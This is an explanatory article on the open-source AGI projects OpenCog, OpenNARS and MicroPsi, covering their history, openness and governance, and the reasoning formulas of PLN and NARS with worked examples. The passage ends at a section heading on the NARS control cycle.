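# OpenCog, OpenNARS and MicroPsi: the aims and record of open-source artificial general intelligence projects

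## What open-source AGI projects are and why they were started

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can learn and act across many kinds of task, as people do. An open-source AGI project tries to build such a machine as software that anyone may download, read, change and share. A few small groups have attempted this since the early 2000s. The three best-known systems are OpenCog, which grew out of the work of the American researcher Ben Goertzel; OpenNARS, based on a design by Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University; and MicroPsi, by the German cognitive scientist Joscha Bach. None has reached general intelligence, and the AI systems most people now use come from a different line of research. OpenCog's successor, Hyperon, was still under development in 2026.

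### Basic terms

The founders never fully agreed on what "general" should mean. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book Wang and Goertzel edited together, describes intelligence as a general-purpose capability that extends to fundamentally new areas. Goertzel defines it as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, a definition he repeated in a talk that *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) reproduces at length. In *From NARS to a Thinking Machine*, Wang judges a system by what it can learn to do rather than what it can already do. By his definition, a program that knows almost nothing could still count as intelligent, so a single test score reveals little about it.

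A cognitive architecture is a design that specifies the parts of a mind (memory, reasoning, motivation, action) and how they interact. Researchers usually implement it as software. ACT-R, an architecture that psychologists use, has a memory for facts, a set of if-then rules, and equations that determine which rule applies next and how quickly it recalls a fact. Researchers use ACT-R to build a model of a task, such as solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and compare the model's results with those of people.

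A symbolic system stores knowledge as explicit statements and uses stated rules to derive new ones. For example, it can derive "a canary is an animal" from "a canary is a bird" and "birds are animals." The best-known large example is Cyc, whose team expected to encode at least a million facts about everyday life.

A neural network, by contrast, consists of many simple numerical units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them until the network produces the right outputs. A network trained on enough labelled photographs of cats and dogs can tell the two apart without anyone writing rules for doing so. Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers. AlphaGo, which beat leading human players at the board game Go, relied on it. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text. LLMs are at the core of today's leading AI systems, including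 ChatGPT.

### A field with its own name

The first AI researchers, in the 1950s, wanted to build thinking machines. Wang's online overview *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, updated as recently as February 2026) describes how most researchers turned to programs for particular domains in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the original problem had proved so hard. AGI researchers call this work "narrow AI", sometimes disparagingly, but there was good reason for the change. As a teenager, Goertzel came across a program that ran on very modest hardware and played checkers better than he did, and he has said he understood why some researchers came to suspect that human intelligence was itself a collection of narrow tricks.

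Calls for a return to general-purpose systems grew between about 2004 and 2007. The new field took its name from a book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, which Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin began compiling in 2001 and published, by Wang's account, in 2006, though others may have used the phrase before. The field was still small in June 2007, when Wang's outline for a talk in Shanghai (2007) listed thirteen active AGI projects with ample technical publications. The list included Wang's own project and Goertzel's, which was still a company's private code, but not MicroPsi.

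The first meeting under the new name was a workshop on May 20 and 21, 2006, attended by around 40 researchers. Goertzel (2007), in *ANNOUNCEMENT*, placed it in Bethesda, Maryland; the bibliography dblp, in *Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, lists it under nearby Washington, DC. The first full conference, from which the series is numbered, took place at the University of Memphis on March 1 to 3, 2008. According to the organisers' website, AGI-08 (2008), more than 130 people attended the conference and more than 60 attended an accompanying workshop. The organisers accepted 49 of 66 submissions, whereas the big AI conferences reject most papers. They also founded a journal. The eighteenth conference was held in Reykjavik in August 2025.

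All three founders had papers at AGI-08 in Memphis. Bach contributed "Seven Principles of Synthetic Intelligence", Wang contributed "What Do You Mean by 'AI'?", and Goertzel and the software developer David Hart described OpenCog in a workshop paper.

### The three projects

OpenCog came from Goertzel's firm, Novamente, which in 2008 opened significant portions of the code for its proprietary Novamente Cognition Engine. The project started from the idea that no single method of learning or reasoning is enough for general intelligence, so several methods should work on one shared store of knowledge, where one can help when another gets stuck. Goertzel calls this hypothesis cognitive synergy. Goertzel (2010) recalled in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that Novamente shared the cost of starting the project with the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence,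 a California nonprofit now known as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute's email newsletter, *February 2008 Update* (2008), announced the project without setting a date for the first release.

The software was then released in stages. In May, Goertzel (2008) was still writing to fellow developers about what would happen "once the code and docs are released". That summer Google paid 11 students to work on OpenCog and a sister project in bioinformatics. Goertzel reported in *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008), on the Google Open Source Blog, that one of them had made a lot of progress in moving the program's rules for uncertain reasoning from Novamente's private code into the public version. Although the project launched in 2008, a developer writing as ferrouswheel (2009) still listed the software as "pre-1.0" in *Project details for OpenCog* in January 2009.

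OpenNARS is the open-source version of the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), a design that Wang has worked on since the mid-1980s and that was the subject of his 1995 doctoral dissertation. He starts from the belief that intelligence is the ability to adapt while short of both knowledge and computing resources. A system in that position must answer in real time, accept tasks its designer did not foresee, and learn from experience because it can never know enough at the start. Wang also wanted to use as few assumptions and techniques as possible, partly to make the theory precise enough to check and partly because a small project lacked the resources for a large design. In *Implementations and Demonstrations*, he dates the open-source version to January 2008. Within weeks, Geldart (2008), at the University of Durham in England, announced in *Library-fication of OpenNARS* that he had reworked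 the code so that other programs could use it as a component. Wang replied that the open-source project was now "becoming real".

Bach started from the Psi theory, the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner's account of how needs, emotion and thought interact, which computer scientists had paid little attention to. Bach restated the theory more formally and turned it into software that simulates creatures with bodily and intellectual urges, whose emotional state alters how they perceive and think. He and his collaborators developed the first version in the early 2000s, and his book on the theory and the architecture, *Principles of Synthetic Intelligence*, appeared in 2009. A rewritten version, MicroPsi 2, followed in 2012, and its source code is public.

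### A framework or a mind

The name OpenCog referred to two things that people often confused. The first was the OpenCog Framework, a set of tools for building AI programs. On the project's early home page, *The Open Cognition Project*, the developers compared it to an operating system. It supplied a shared memory, a scheduler to divide computing time among processes, and a standard way to plug in new algorithms. The second was OpenCog Prime, Goertzel's own design for a thinking machine. In August 2008, Hart (2008) presented it in *OpenCog Prime Wikibook and Roadmap* as an application built with the framework. In principle, a researcher who thought Goertzel's theory of mind was wrong could discard Prime and keep the framework, and the Singularity Institute expressly invited replacement architectures in its launch email.

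NARS offers no such choice. It has one logic, one kind of memory and one control mechanism, and the OpenNARS project describes its aim as a unified theory, model and system for AI as a whole. Several outsiders have rewritten the program in another language or made it faster, but a version with a different logic would no longer be NARS. MicroPsi falls somewhere in between, since users can build many different agents with it, but its treatment of motivation comes from Dörner's theory.

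Wang's overview distinguishes three kinds of project. Some join existing techniques, which may prove incompatible. Others design an architecture first and fill in its modules afterwards, but the modules may be hard to coordinate. Others extend a single technique to cover everything, though it may not extend that far. The choice also affects what counts as success, because a framework can be useful if people adopt it for something, even if nobody builds a mind with it, while a single design has to work.

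### Code, weights and governance

"Open" has at least three meanings in AI, and a project can be open in one sense but not the others. Open source code is human-readable code under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. OpenCog's developers chose version 2 of the GNU General Public License, which Linux also uses, for their planned first release. This licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the source code of the changes.

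Open weights differ from open source. A company can publish a neural network's weights, the numbers learned in training, while keeping the training data and much of the training software private, as Meta did with its Llama models. Users can then run and adapt the network, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what it learned from. In 2008 this distinction hardly mattered to OpenCog or OpenNARS, because their knowledge consisted largely of explicit statements that a person could read, and most of what they had to publish was code.

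Open governance concerns who makes the decisions. The volunteers behind Debian, a version of Linux, elect their leader every year, while other projects publish all their code but let one person or company decide which changes go in. The AGI projects began closer to the second pattern. The Singularity Institute promised a "highly-inclusive approach" to contributions once OpenCog 1.0 was out, but it also named Goertzel and Hart, who both held posts at the institute, as the managers. At OpenNARS, Geldart's version was in a separate folder beside Wang's original. When a newcomer asked which one to use, Wang left the choice to him, and added that he himself would probably copy some of Geldart's changes and leave out a new input language Geldart had begun.

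### Why they published the code

The most practical reason for going open source was to recruit more people. *OpenCog*, an article by the project's supporters from early 2009, explained that Novamente had opened its code to bring in more programmers and thinkers than a small software firm could employ. The launch email also sought volunteers, asking them to join a discussion group before there was any release to work on. Goertzel and others later argued in *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, a statement hosted by the AI company iCog Labs, that no company or government laboratory could match the range of culture and expertise in a large open-source project such as Linux.

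Linux may have been a misleading model for open-source AGI projects. Strangers can share work only if it divides into pieces that one person can finish without mastering the whole. Goertzel noticed this in the first summer, when the most successful student projects cut off "summer sized chunks". Cognitive synergy makes the work harder to divide, because the value of each part depends on how well it works with the rest.

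The second reason was that outsiders could check the work. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) cited Linus's law, a programmers' maxim that with enough people looking, every bug is easy for someone to find. They thought a closed team would struggle to get criticism of the same quality, and that outside theorists could not find flaws in a design they had never seen. (Joel Pitt was one of the two programmers the Singularity Institute had hired for OpenCog in 2008.) Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin had made a similar case at the Memphis workshop. In *Open Source AI*, he doubted that anyone could prove mathematically that an AI would stay friendly to people, as some researchers hoped to do. But he argued that even a successful proof would need to be published, because proofs often contain mistakes and outsiders would have to confirm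 that the actual system met the proof's conditions.

Hibbard's larger argument was that people who design a superhuman AI, or control the money for it, in effect act for all of humanity, whether they want to or not. Like anyone who acts for others, they may be tempted to serve themselves, and the stakes would make the temptation intense. The usual remedy for corruption is transparency, which for AI means an open design. Hibbard acknowledged that malicious or incompetent people could use the design too, and answered that well-meaning developers would have to outcompete them. He also rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons, where secrecy has arguably helped, because an elite that uses nuclear weapons destroys wealth and loses legitimacy, whereas an elite that uses AI selfishly only becomes stronger. His evidence that openness brings out the best in people came from his own visualization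 software, and he called it anecdotal.

Goertzel and Pitt shared the distrust of "self-appointed elite groups" and noted that a secret project offers little protection if someone subverts its leaders or a member defects. They described their preference for openness as an intuition, and conceded that terrorists might turn a public AGI project into something very dangerous.

The need for more contributors seems to have driven OpenCog's decision to go open source in 2008, and the argument against concentrated power seems to have become more prominent afterwards. The launch email gives far more space to shared tools than to concentrated power, and it mentions the political argument only as the view of Hibbard, who made the argument in 2008 but was not one of the three founders. Wang's replies on the OpenNARS mailing list that spring are about code. Goertzel has said that he was already thinking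 in the 1990s about how to keep early AGI away from centralised bodies with narrow goals, and that in 1995 he announced a future run for US president on a "decentralizationist" platform, but he was recalling this in 2023.

The Singularity Institute itself told its supporters that open-source AGI carried "obvious risks" as the software grew more intelligent, and that its staff were studying the problem. It expected to have time because OpenCog's early versions would "fall extremely short of AGI".

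## How the original OpenCog worked and what it was used for

OpenCog was the third system Goertzel built on the idea that a mind is a large network of linked items, with many different processes working on it at once. The first was Webmind, which he and his colleagues developed from 1997 to 2001, and the second was the Novamente Cognition Engine. The software changed a good deal from one system to the next, though the underlying idea stayed much the same.

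### From Webmind to OpenCog

At its peak, Webmind's team had 50 scientists and engineers on four continents. The company failed in late March 2001, when technology start-ups could no longer raise money, and Goertzel (2001) described its program a few weeks later in *The Webmind AI Engine*. The program consisted of many small software objects that acted with some independence. Nodes represented things such as texts, concepts and series of numbers, and links represented the relationships between them. There were about 100 types of node and a dozen types of link. Objects called wanderers moved between nodes, compared their links and built new ones. Goertzel expected to finish a first full version within 18 to 24 months if he could find the money.

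He acknowledged that the existing version was too slow and used too much memory to run all the code for its central processes, so the team had never tried some of them in realistic situations or in interesting combinations. It also had many adjustable settings that affected one another, and the developers ended up tuning the program and debugging it at the same time.

Novamente reversed this design. Webmind's main loop went through the objects in the network and gave each one a turn to run its own processes. Novamente's loop went through the processes, and the nodes and links became data in a central store, the Atomspace. Goertzel and colleagues attribute the change to hardware. Webmind's arrangement would suit a machine with thousands of small independent processors, but ordinary computers keep memory and processing separate and run Novamente's arrangement faster. Wang, who had been Webmind's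 first paid employee, also worked on Novamente.

By the mid-2000s Novamente had most of the parts that OpenCog later became known for. Goertzel's *Virtual Easter Egg Hunting* lists probabilistic logic, a method for evolving programs, a search for recurring patterns, and an artificial economy to decide which items deserved attention. The full architecture did not exist yet, as Goertzel acknowledged, and most of the paper describes what the system should do once it was complete.

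The 2008 release left this design largely unchanged but made the code public, so more people could work on it. The developer Linas Vepstas later made the main technical addition, the pattern matcher. It began as a search tool for the Atomspace and grew into a programming system of its own.

### The Atomspace and the pattern matcher

The Atomspace is a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (links). One node might stand for "sparrow" and another for "bird", and an inheritance link from the first to the second records that a sparrow is a bird. A link in the Atomspace can join any number of nodes, not just two as in an ordinary graph. It can also join other links, so the Atomspace can store statements about statements. To record that Mary believes sparrows are birds, a program connects the node for Mary to the inheritance link between "sparrow" and "bird".

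OpenCog's developers call both nodes and links Atoms. Any program can add them, including a parser reading English sentences or the software behind a robot's camera. The Atomspace keeps only one copy of each Atom and indexes it, so every other part of OpenCog can find it quickly. Goertzel expected most Atoms to stand for things like a particular percept, a fragment of a concept or a step in a procedure, and an Atom need not match any English word.

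Atoms never change once they exist, but each has changeable values attached to it, such as the probability that a statement is true. OpenCog's documentation compares the Atoms to pipes and the values to the water in them. *Differentiable Probabilistic Logic Networks* (Potapov, Belikov and colleagues, 2019) explains that the two are separate because Atoms are indexed, so creating and deleting them takes a lot of computation. An Atom for the number 7 is useful for recording that 7 is prime, but creating one for the brightness of every pixel in a video would be impractical.

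The pattern matcher takes a pattern with blanks and finds every way to fill them so that the result is already in the graph. It can then add something new for each match. Potapov and colleagues use a rule with three blanks: if X is a Y, and Y is a Z, add the statement that X is a Z. If the Atomspace already has "a sparrow is a bird" and "a bird is an animal", the matcher adds "a sparrow is an animal".

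Patterns can be much more complicated. A query can search for baskets that contain only red balls, which means finding the baskets, checking that they contain balls, and then testing every ball. Queries are themselves graphs stored in the Atomspace, so a program can also search in reverse. A chatbot, for example, starts with a sentence and looks for all the stored patterns that fit it.

This flexibility made OpenCog hard to use. Its developers apologised in the documentation for a "challenging learning curve", and described Atomese, the Atomspace's own language, as too verbose and awkward for people to write by hand. They meant it for other programs to read and write.

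### Probabilistic Logic Networks

The pattern matcher can produce the statement that a sparrow is an animal, but it can't calculate how strongly to believe it. OpenCog used Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) for that. Each statement PLN takes as input has two numbers, a strength, which is the estimated probability that the statement is true, and a confidence, which reflects how certain that estimate is. PLN then produces new statements with their own strength and confidence. Goertzel originally wanted PLN to behave somewhat like Wang's NARS when evidence was scarce and like ordinary statistics when it was plentiful.

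The most basic rule is deduction, which goes from "A is B" and "B is C" to "A is C". Goertzel (2024), in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence*, gives the standard formula for the strength of the conclusion:

sAC = sAB·sBC + (1 − sAB)(sC − sB·sBC) / (1 − sB)

Here sAB is the probability that something is a B if it is an A, and sBC and sAC are defined the same way. The term sB is the probability that something picked at random is a B, and sC is the probability that it is a C.

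The formula splits the As into those that are also Bs and those that are not. PLN assumes that the As that are Bs are Cs as often as Bs in general are, which gives the first part, sAB·sBC. It assumes that the remaining As are Cs as often as other things outside B are. That rate is (sC − sB·sBC) / (1 − sB), the share of all things that are Cs but not Bs divided by the share that are not Bs.

Suppose sAB and sBC are both 0.9, sB is 0.2 and sC is 0.4. The first part is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Outside B, the share of things that are C is (0.4 − 0.18) / 0.8 = 0.275. One A in ten falls outside B, which adds 0.1 × 0.275 = 0.0275, so the strength of "A is C" is 0.81 + 0.0275 = 0.8375.

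Both steps assume independence, meaning that once you know whether something is a B, learning that it is also an A doesn't change the probability that it is a C. This is often false. Penguins are birds, and most birds fly, so if sAB is 1 and sBC is 0.9, the formula gives a 90% chance that a penguin flies. The system needs separate evidence about penguins to correct this, and the rule has no way to detect the error.

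Goertzel calls the assumption crude but notes that other probabilistic methods make similar ones. He also gives an alternative formula, based on treating each concept as a circle in a space of features: sAC = sAB·sBC / min(1, sAB + sBC). With both premises at 0.9, it gives 0.81, close to the first answer. With both at 0.3 and the other numbers unchanged, the standard formula gives 0.3875 and the circle formula gives 0.15. So when the premises are weak, the conclusion depends heavily on which assumption the programmer picked.

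PLN also needs values for sB and sC, which depend on the context. In Goertzel's example, "cat" is more probable than "hydrogen atom" in everyday life and much less probable in astrophysics. The system could not observe most of these values directly, so it would have to infer them too.

In induction, PLN infers "A is C" from "B is A" and "B is C". It uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, to turn "B is A" into "A is B", and then applies deduction. Suppose all ravens are black, one bird in a hundred is a raven, a tenth of all things are birds and a tenth of all things are black. PLN then estimates that about 10.8% of birds are black. This is only slightly above the 10% for all things, which is reasonable because so few birds are ravens.

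Useful conclusions usually take many steps, so OpenCog's Unified Rule Engine chained rules together, either forwards from known statements or backwards from a question. Confidence falls as a chain gets longer. In the simplest approximation, a conclusion's confidence is the product of its premises' confidences, so ten premises with a confidence of 0.9 each give a conclusion with a confidence of about 0.35. The engine also had to choose which rule to apply to which statements, and the number of possible chains grew very fast. Potapov and colleagues describe a forward search that chose at random.

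### MOSES and ECAN

MOSES (Meta-Optimizing Semantic Evolutionary Search) learns small programs. Moshe Looks described it in his 2006 doctoral dissertation at Washington University. A user supplies a way of scoring programs, often a set of examples with the right answers. MOSES starts from a simple program, tries many variations on it, keeps those that score best, and varies those in turn. Given medical data, for example, it might find that the rule "gene 1 is active and gene 2 is not" picks out most patients with a disease. A person can read that rule, which is seldom true of what a neural network learns.

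MOSES differs from simpler evolutionary methods in two ways. It rewrites every program in a standard form, so that "A" and "not not A" count as the same program and the search does not test both. It can also build a statistical model of which features good programs share, and use it to choose which programs to try next. When programs score equally well, MOSES ranks shorter ones higher.

ECAN (Economic Attention Networks) determines what the rest of the system should work on, since an Atomspace may hold millions of Atoms and PLN cannot reason about all of them at once. It gives each Atom a balance in two currencies: short-term importance, which determines its share of processor time, and long-term importance, which determines whether it stays in memory. Atoms gain currency when they are useful to a process, lose some as rent for the attention they receive, and pass some along links to related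 Atoms. Some of these links record only that two Atoms have tended to be useful at the same time.

If someone mentions a ball to a virtual dog, the Atom for "ball" gains short-term importance and passes some of it to "throw" and "fetch". PLN then has a short list of things to reason about. OpenCog may delete Atoms with very little long-term importance. Goertzel chose the economic approach because it needed little computation, and accepted that slower methods might be more accurate.

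### CogPrime and cognitive synergy

The plan for combining these parts was the design that the project launched as OpenCog Prime. It later became CogPrime, and Goertzel (2012), in *CogPrime Overview*, summarised it ahead of a book of more than 1,000 pages. CogPrime assigns a different method to each kind of knowledge:

| Kind of knowledge | Example | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Declarative (facts) | Steps make it possible to reach high places | PLN |
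| Procedural (how to do things) | The sequence of moves for building steps | MOSES, or a simpler search for easy cases |
| Episodic (events) | Watching someone else build steps | An internal simulation of the world |
| Attentional (what matters now) | The object on the high ledge | ECAN |
| Sensory | The shape and position of the blocks | DeSTIN, a separate deep learning system |
| Intentional (goals) | Getting the object | PLN and ECAN together |

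The examples come from a task Goertzel's team was working on at the time, in a game world modelled on Minecraft. A character watches another build steps to reach something. Later it wants a different object that is out of reach, and has to work out that steps would help. If there are no blocks around, it should think of a ladder, or ask someone tall. Goertzel wanted general methods to produce this behaviour with little help from a teacher. He did not want a program written specially for the task, since that would be fairly easy.

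Cognitive synergy is his explanation of why the methods should work together when each fails alone. Each method alone faces a combinatorial explosion. A program with 40 yes-or-no choices has about a trillion variants, far too many for MOSES to try. But if PLN can settle 20 of those choices using known facts, only about a million variants are left. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), an outside review of several designs, gives a similar example in which MOSES stalls without finding an answer with high confidence, then uses PLN and the stored facts to continue.

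Goertzel (2017), in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, tried to state this mathematically. Roughly, a process is stuck when it can no longer make progress with reasonable effort. Two processes have synergy if, when one is stuck, translating its problem into the other's terms, working on it there and translating the result back takes less effort than carrying on as before. So ease of translation matters as much as the quality of each method. This is also why Goertzel thought projects that connect the best available components from different teams were unlikely to succeed. He thought the parts had to be designed for one another from the start.

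### What evidence there is for synergy

Goertzel's team presented cognitive synergy as a hypothesis, and it remained one. In the abstract of *Cognitive Synergy between Procedural and Declarative Learning*, a 2011 paper on virtual characters and robots, Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues wrote that synergy "may serve as a foundation" for advanced AGI. Six years later, Goertzel's formal model was still a step towards "evaluating the degree of cognitive synergy" in real designs.

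The closest thing to a demonstration was work by Goertzel and others, cited by Potapov and colleagues, that combined two of the parts, PLN and MOSES. MOSES found patterns in data on gene activity, and PLN generalised them using an existing catalogue of gene functions. PLN did build on MOSES's results, but we cannot tell from a single case study how much the combination gained over either method alone with the same computing time.

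In 2019, Potapov and colleagues tried another combination by rewriting PLN's formulas in PyTorch, a standard toolkit for neural networks, so that the system could learn the strengths of its statements from its mistakes. In their test it had to say whether particular apples and bananas were red, green or yellow. After training, the strength of "apples are green" correctly matched the share of green apples in the examples. The researchers noted that PLN could have got the same number by counting, and that the method was meant for longer chains of reasoning, where counting is harder. They also pointed out that if the system learns the formulas and the strengths at the same time, it can reach the right conclusions while the strengths lose their meaning as probabilities, which would undo one of the main advantages of using logic.

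Synergy is hard to test properly before every part works, because the full hypothesis concerns a complete system, and a complete CogPrime never existed. Goertzel had already observed that each part of Webmind got much of its meaning from its interaction with the others. If that is right, a half-built system might perform badly even if the design is sound, so a poor result would not count against the theory. But this also means that no result could have counted against it for more than a decade, because only half-built systems existed.

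A smaller test was possible, though, because the claim that PLN can help MOSES when it gets stuck involves only two programs, and both existed by 2008. Researchers could have run MOSES on a set of problems where it gets stuck, with and without PLN's help, for the same computing time, and compared the results. A series of such comparisons would have been far more informative than further descriptions of the whole system.

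The developers later disagreed about which parts were worth keeping. OpenCog's project page, which names Vepstas as its contact, lists PLN, the rule engine, the attention system and the original MOSES among its "fossils", experiments that were "educational and fun, but turned out to be unworkable". The Atomspace is still actively maintained. Goertzel's group kept all of these ideas and planned to rebuild them in Hyperon, so they evidently blamed the old software more than the ideas.

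### Virtual dogs and the first robots

OpenCog's best-known early application was controlling dogs in virtual worlds. Novamente had already used its engine to teach a simulated humanoid to play fetch and tag, and in 2007 and 2008 the team used a variant of OpenCog called the OpenPetBrain to control the dogs. *Goertzel CV May 2021* (Goertzel, 2021) lists work of this kind for the Electric Sheep Company, which built content for virtual worlds.

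The dogs learned new tricks by imitation and from rewards. They responded to simple commands and questions in English, and explored their surroundings without being told to. They remembered what had happened to them, which affected what they did next. Goertzel wrote that they were not nearly as intelligent as real dogs. He listed their abilities without giving success rates, so it is hard to tell how many examples a dog needed or how often it failed.

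In a virtual world, a program also avoids most of the difficulty of seeing and moving. It can read the position of the ball directly instead of finding it in a camera image. The team faced these difficulties in 2009 and 2010, when it connected OpenCog to a Nao, a small commercial humanoid robot. A separate system handled perception and movement, and Goertzel described its link to OpenCog as "extremely simplistic". He wanted a much closer connection, in which reasoning and perception could influence each other.

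### Sophia

OpenCog's most famous association is with Sophia, a robot with a lifelike face, made by Hanson Robotics of Hong Kong. Sophia first appeared in 2016, gave speeches and interviews around the world, and received Saudi citizenship in 2017. Many people got the impression that an early AGI was speaking. For example, the Carboncopies Foundation wrote in *The OpenCog Foundation* that OpenCog "provides intelligence for Sophia".

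By Goertzel's own account, the robot Sophia ran on OpenCog only some of the time, mainly in research trials. For speeches, and for some interviews with questions agreed in advance, it played back a prepared script. In freer conversation, a chatbot chose its replies from a large stock of templates.

Even in those trials, people had written much of what the robot said. OpenCog's dialogue program, Ghost, was compatible with ChatScript, a language for writing rules that pair a pattern of words with a reply. According to OpenCog's notes on its main code repository, Ghost, unlike an ordinary chatbot, could also take in what the robot's cameras picked up and control the robot's movements. A rule could therefore respond to someone's face as well as their words, and answer with a gesture as well as a sentence. Another component, OpenPsi, helped select actions using a model of psychological states.

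OpenCog connected speech, sight and movement and chose among possible responses, which was useful engineering but a long way from understanding a conversation. The developers described the code in their notes as a laboratory for combining AI methods in humanoid robots, with equipment ranging "from well-polished to mostly-broken", and as very far from AGI. The software for Sophia and an earlier Hanson character, Eva, is now also obsolete.

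### Genomics, finance and language

Outside robotics, developers mostly used single parts of OpenCog. In biology, one project combined PLN with RelEx, a program that extracts relationships from English sentences, and applied them to abstracts from PubMed, the main database of medical research. If one abstract reports that a gene affects a certain protein, and another links that protein to a cancer, PLN can propose a hypothesis for a biologist to check, connecting the gene to the cancer in a way that neither paper mentions.

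Other teams used MOSES to look for patterns in genetic data. It suits this task well because biologists want to know which genes matter as well as whether the prediction is right. OpenCog's project page lists MOZI and Rejuve.bio as organisations that used its genomics software, and mentions a project to predict risk from clinicians' notes, but gives no results for any of them.

Even less is public about OpenCog's use in finance. By July 2012 Goertzel was chief scientist of Aidyia Holdings, a Hong Kong firm that made financial predictions, according to *Consciousness and Thinking Machines* (2012), from the technology think tank IEET. OpenCog's developers list the firm among their "side quests". Goertzel wrote in 2012 that much of the commercial work with MOSES, including financial prediction, was unpublished. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenCog's tools predicted prices better than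 ordinary statistics would have.

These applications also provide little evidence about general intelligence. A program that finds patterns in gene data is narrow AI, even if its developers built it as one part of a mind. It can show that the part is useful, but it doesn't test the plan for combining the parts.

Unsupervised language learning was closer to the original aim. For most of its history OpenCog handled English with hand-built tools. The link parser, originally from Carnegie Mellon University, used a dictionary of rules about which words can connect, and RelEx turned the parser's output into more abstract relationships. Goertzel saw these tools as a temporary starting point that the system should later revise from experience.

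Vepstas and Goertzel proposed to learn the rules from plain text instead, without anyone labelling nouns or verbs. The program counts how often pairs of words occur near each other and compares this with what chance would produce. It then connects the words of each sentence along the strongest pairs and groups together words that form similar connections, so that "cat" and "dog" should end up in the same class. A person can inspect the resulting grammar, and the link parser can use it.

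Like large language models, the system learns from raw text without labelled grammar, but OpenCog's developers wanted it to produce explicit rules that PLN could reason about. The project page still lists language learning as active research, and describes the existing version, which processes text in large batches, as "mature". Its successor is meant to learn while interacting with its surroundings.

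## How OpenNARS reasons with limited knowledge and time

Wang's premise that an intelligent system is always short of knowledge and resources shaped every part of NARS. An ordinary logic program starts from axioms, statements it treats as permanently true, and can take as long as it needs to find a proof. NARS has no axioms, because new evidence may overturn any statement. It also has a fixed amount of memory, and new questions can arrive at any moment.

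NARS therefore records how much evidence there is for each belief, works in short steps so that it can switch tasks after any of them, and forgets things to make room. *The Conceptual Design of OpenNARS 3.1.0* (Wang, Hammer and colleagues, 2020) divides the system into a language, a logic and a control mechanism. The language, Narsese, determines what the system can state. Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL) determines which conclusions it could draw, and the control mechanism determines which ones it does draw, since there is never time for all of them. By 2020 the language and the logic had become fairly stable, but the control mechanism was still under development.

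### Frequency and confidence

The Narsese for "a robin is a bird" is `<robin --> bird>.` The full stop marks a belief. A question mark in its place would make it a question, and an exclamation mark would make it a goal for the system to bring about.

Every belief has two numbers, which come from counting evidence. If w is the total amount of evidence and w+ is the amount in favour, then:

frequency: f = w+ / w

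confidence: c = w / (w + k)

Here k is a constant, usually 1. Suppose the system has observed nine birds, all of which could fly. Its belief that birds fly has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 9/10. Then it observes a tenth bird that cannot fly. On its own, that observation gives a frequency of 0 and a confidence of 1/2. The revision rule adds this to the earlier evidence, making nine cases in favour out of ten, so f = 0.9 and c = 10/11, or about 0.91. The exception lowers the frequency, but the confidence rises because the system has more evidence.

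Confidence measures how stable a belief's frequency is against new evidence, not the probability that the belief is true. After ten observations with nine in favour, one more will change the frequency to either 10/11 or 9/11. These differ by 1/11, which is 1 minus the confidence. Five heads in ten coin tosses and fifty in a hundred both give a frequency of 0.5, but the confidence is 0.91 after ten tosses and 0.99 after a hundred. Confidence never reaches 1, so every belief stays open to revision.

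This also lets NARS tolerate contradictions. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, whereas in NARS conflicting evidence produces a frequency between 0 and 1. The main danger is counting the same evidence twice, as when someone hears one rumour from two friends and takes it as two reports. Each belief therefore has a list of the inputs it came from, and NARS does not combine two beliefs whose lists overlap.

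### Deduction, induction and a comparison with PLN

Like PLN, NAL can go from "A is B" and "B is C" to "A is C", but it calculates the result differently. Hammer (2022), in *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory*, gives the formulas:

f = f1·f2

c = f1·f2·c1·c2

Suppose NARS stores the beliefs that a robin is a bird and that a bird is an animal, each with a frequency of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.9. It derives that a robin is an animal, with a frequency of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.81. Adding a third such belief to the chain would lower the confidence to 0.73.

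OpenCog's PLN gives the same result here, with a strength of 1 from its standard formula and a confidence of 0.81 from its simplest confidence rule. The two logics differ when the premises are weaker. PLN makes an estimate for the As that are not Bs, while NAL ignores those cases and lowers the confidence. With both premises at 0.3, PLN's answer in the earlier example was 0.3875. NAL gives a frequency of 0.09, but with a confidence of only 0.07 (if both premises have a confidence of 0.9), so the system has almost no evidence either way. If the first premise has a frequency of 0, the confidence is also 0. This makes sense because the fact that a bat is not a bird is no evidence about whether it is an animal.

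NAL therefore doesn't need the general rates of B and C that PLN relies on, but it also can't benefit from them when they are available. In induction, for example, NAL infers from "ravens are birds" and "ravens are black", each at (1.0, 0.9), that birds are black, with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.45. PLN's estimate that about 10.8% of birds are black is far more sensible. However, NAL's conclusion has low confidence because one induction counts as at most one piece of evidence, which limits confidence to 0.5. Later cases can therefore easily change the result. If the system learns that swans and parrots are birds and are not black, the frequency falls to a third.

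Deduction can also produce false conclusions. The penguin example that misled PLN also leads NARS to conclude that penguins fly, with a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.73. That confidence is equivalent to about 2.7 observations. If the system then receives observations of ten penguins that cannot fly, revision lowers the frequency to 0.19.

To choose between actions, the system needs a single number, so it combines frequency and confidence into an expectation:

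e = c(f − 0.5) + 0.5

With no evidence, e is 0.5. A rule that has worked on its only trial has f = 1 and c = 0.5, so e = 0.75. A rule that has worked nine times out of ten has an expectation of 0.86, so NARS picks it over the rule whose single success may have been luck. With k = 1, the formula works out to (w+ + 0.5) / (w + 1), which is the standard Bayesian estimate for someone who starts with half a success and half a failure. The formula therefore has a built-in prior distribution, the starting guess that Bayesian statistics requires, although Hammer counts not having to assume one as an advantage of NARS.

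### The control cycle

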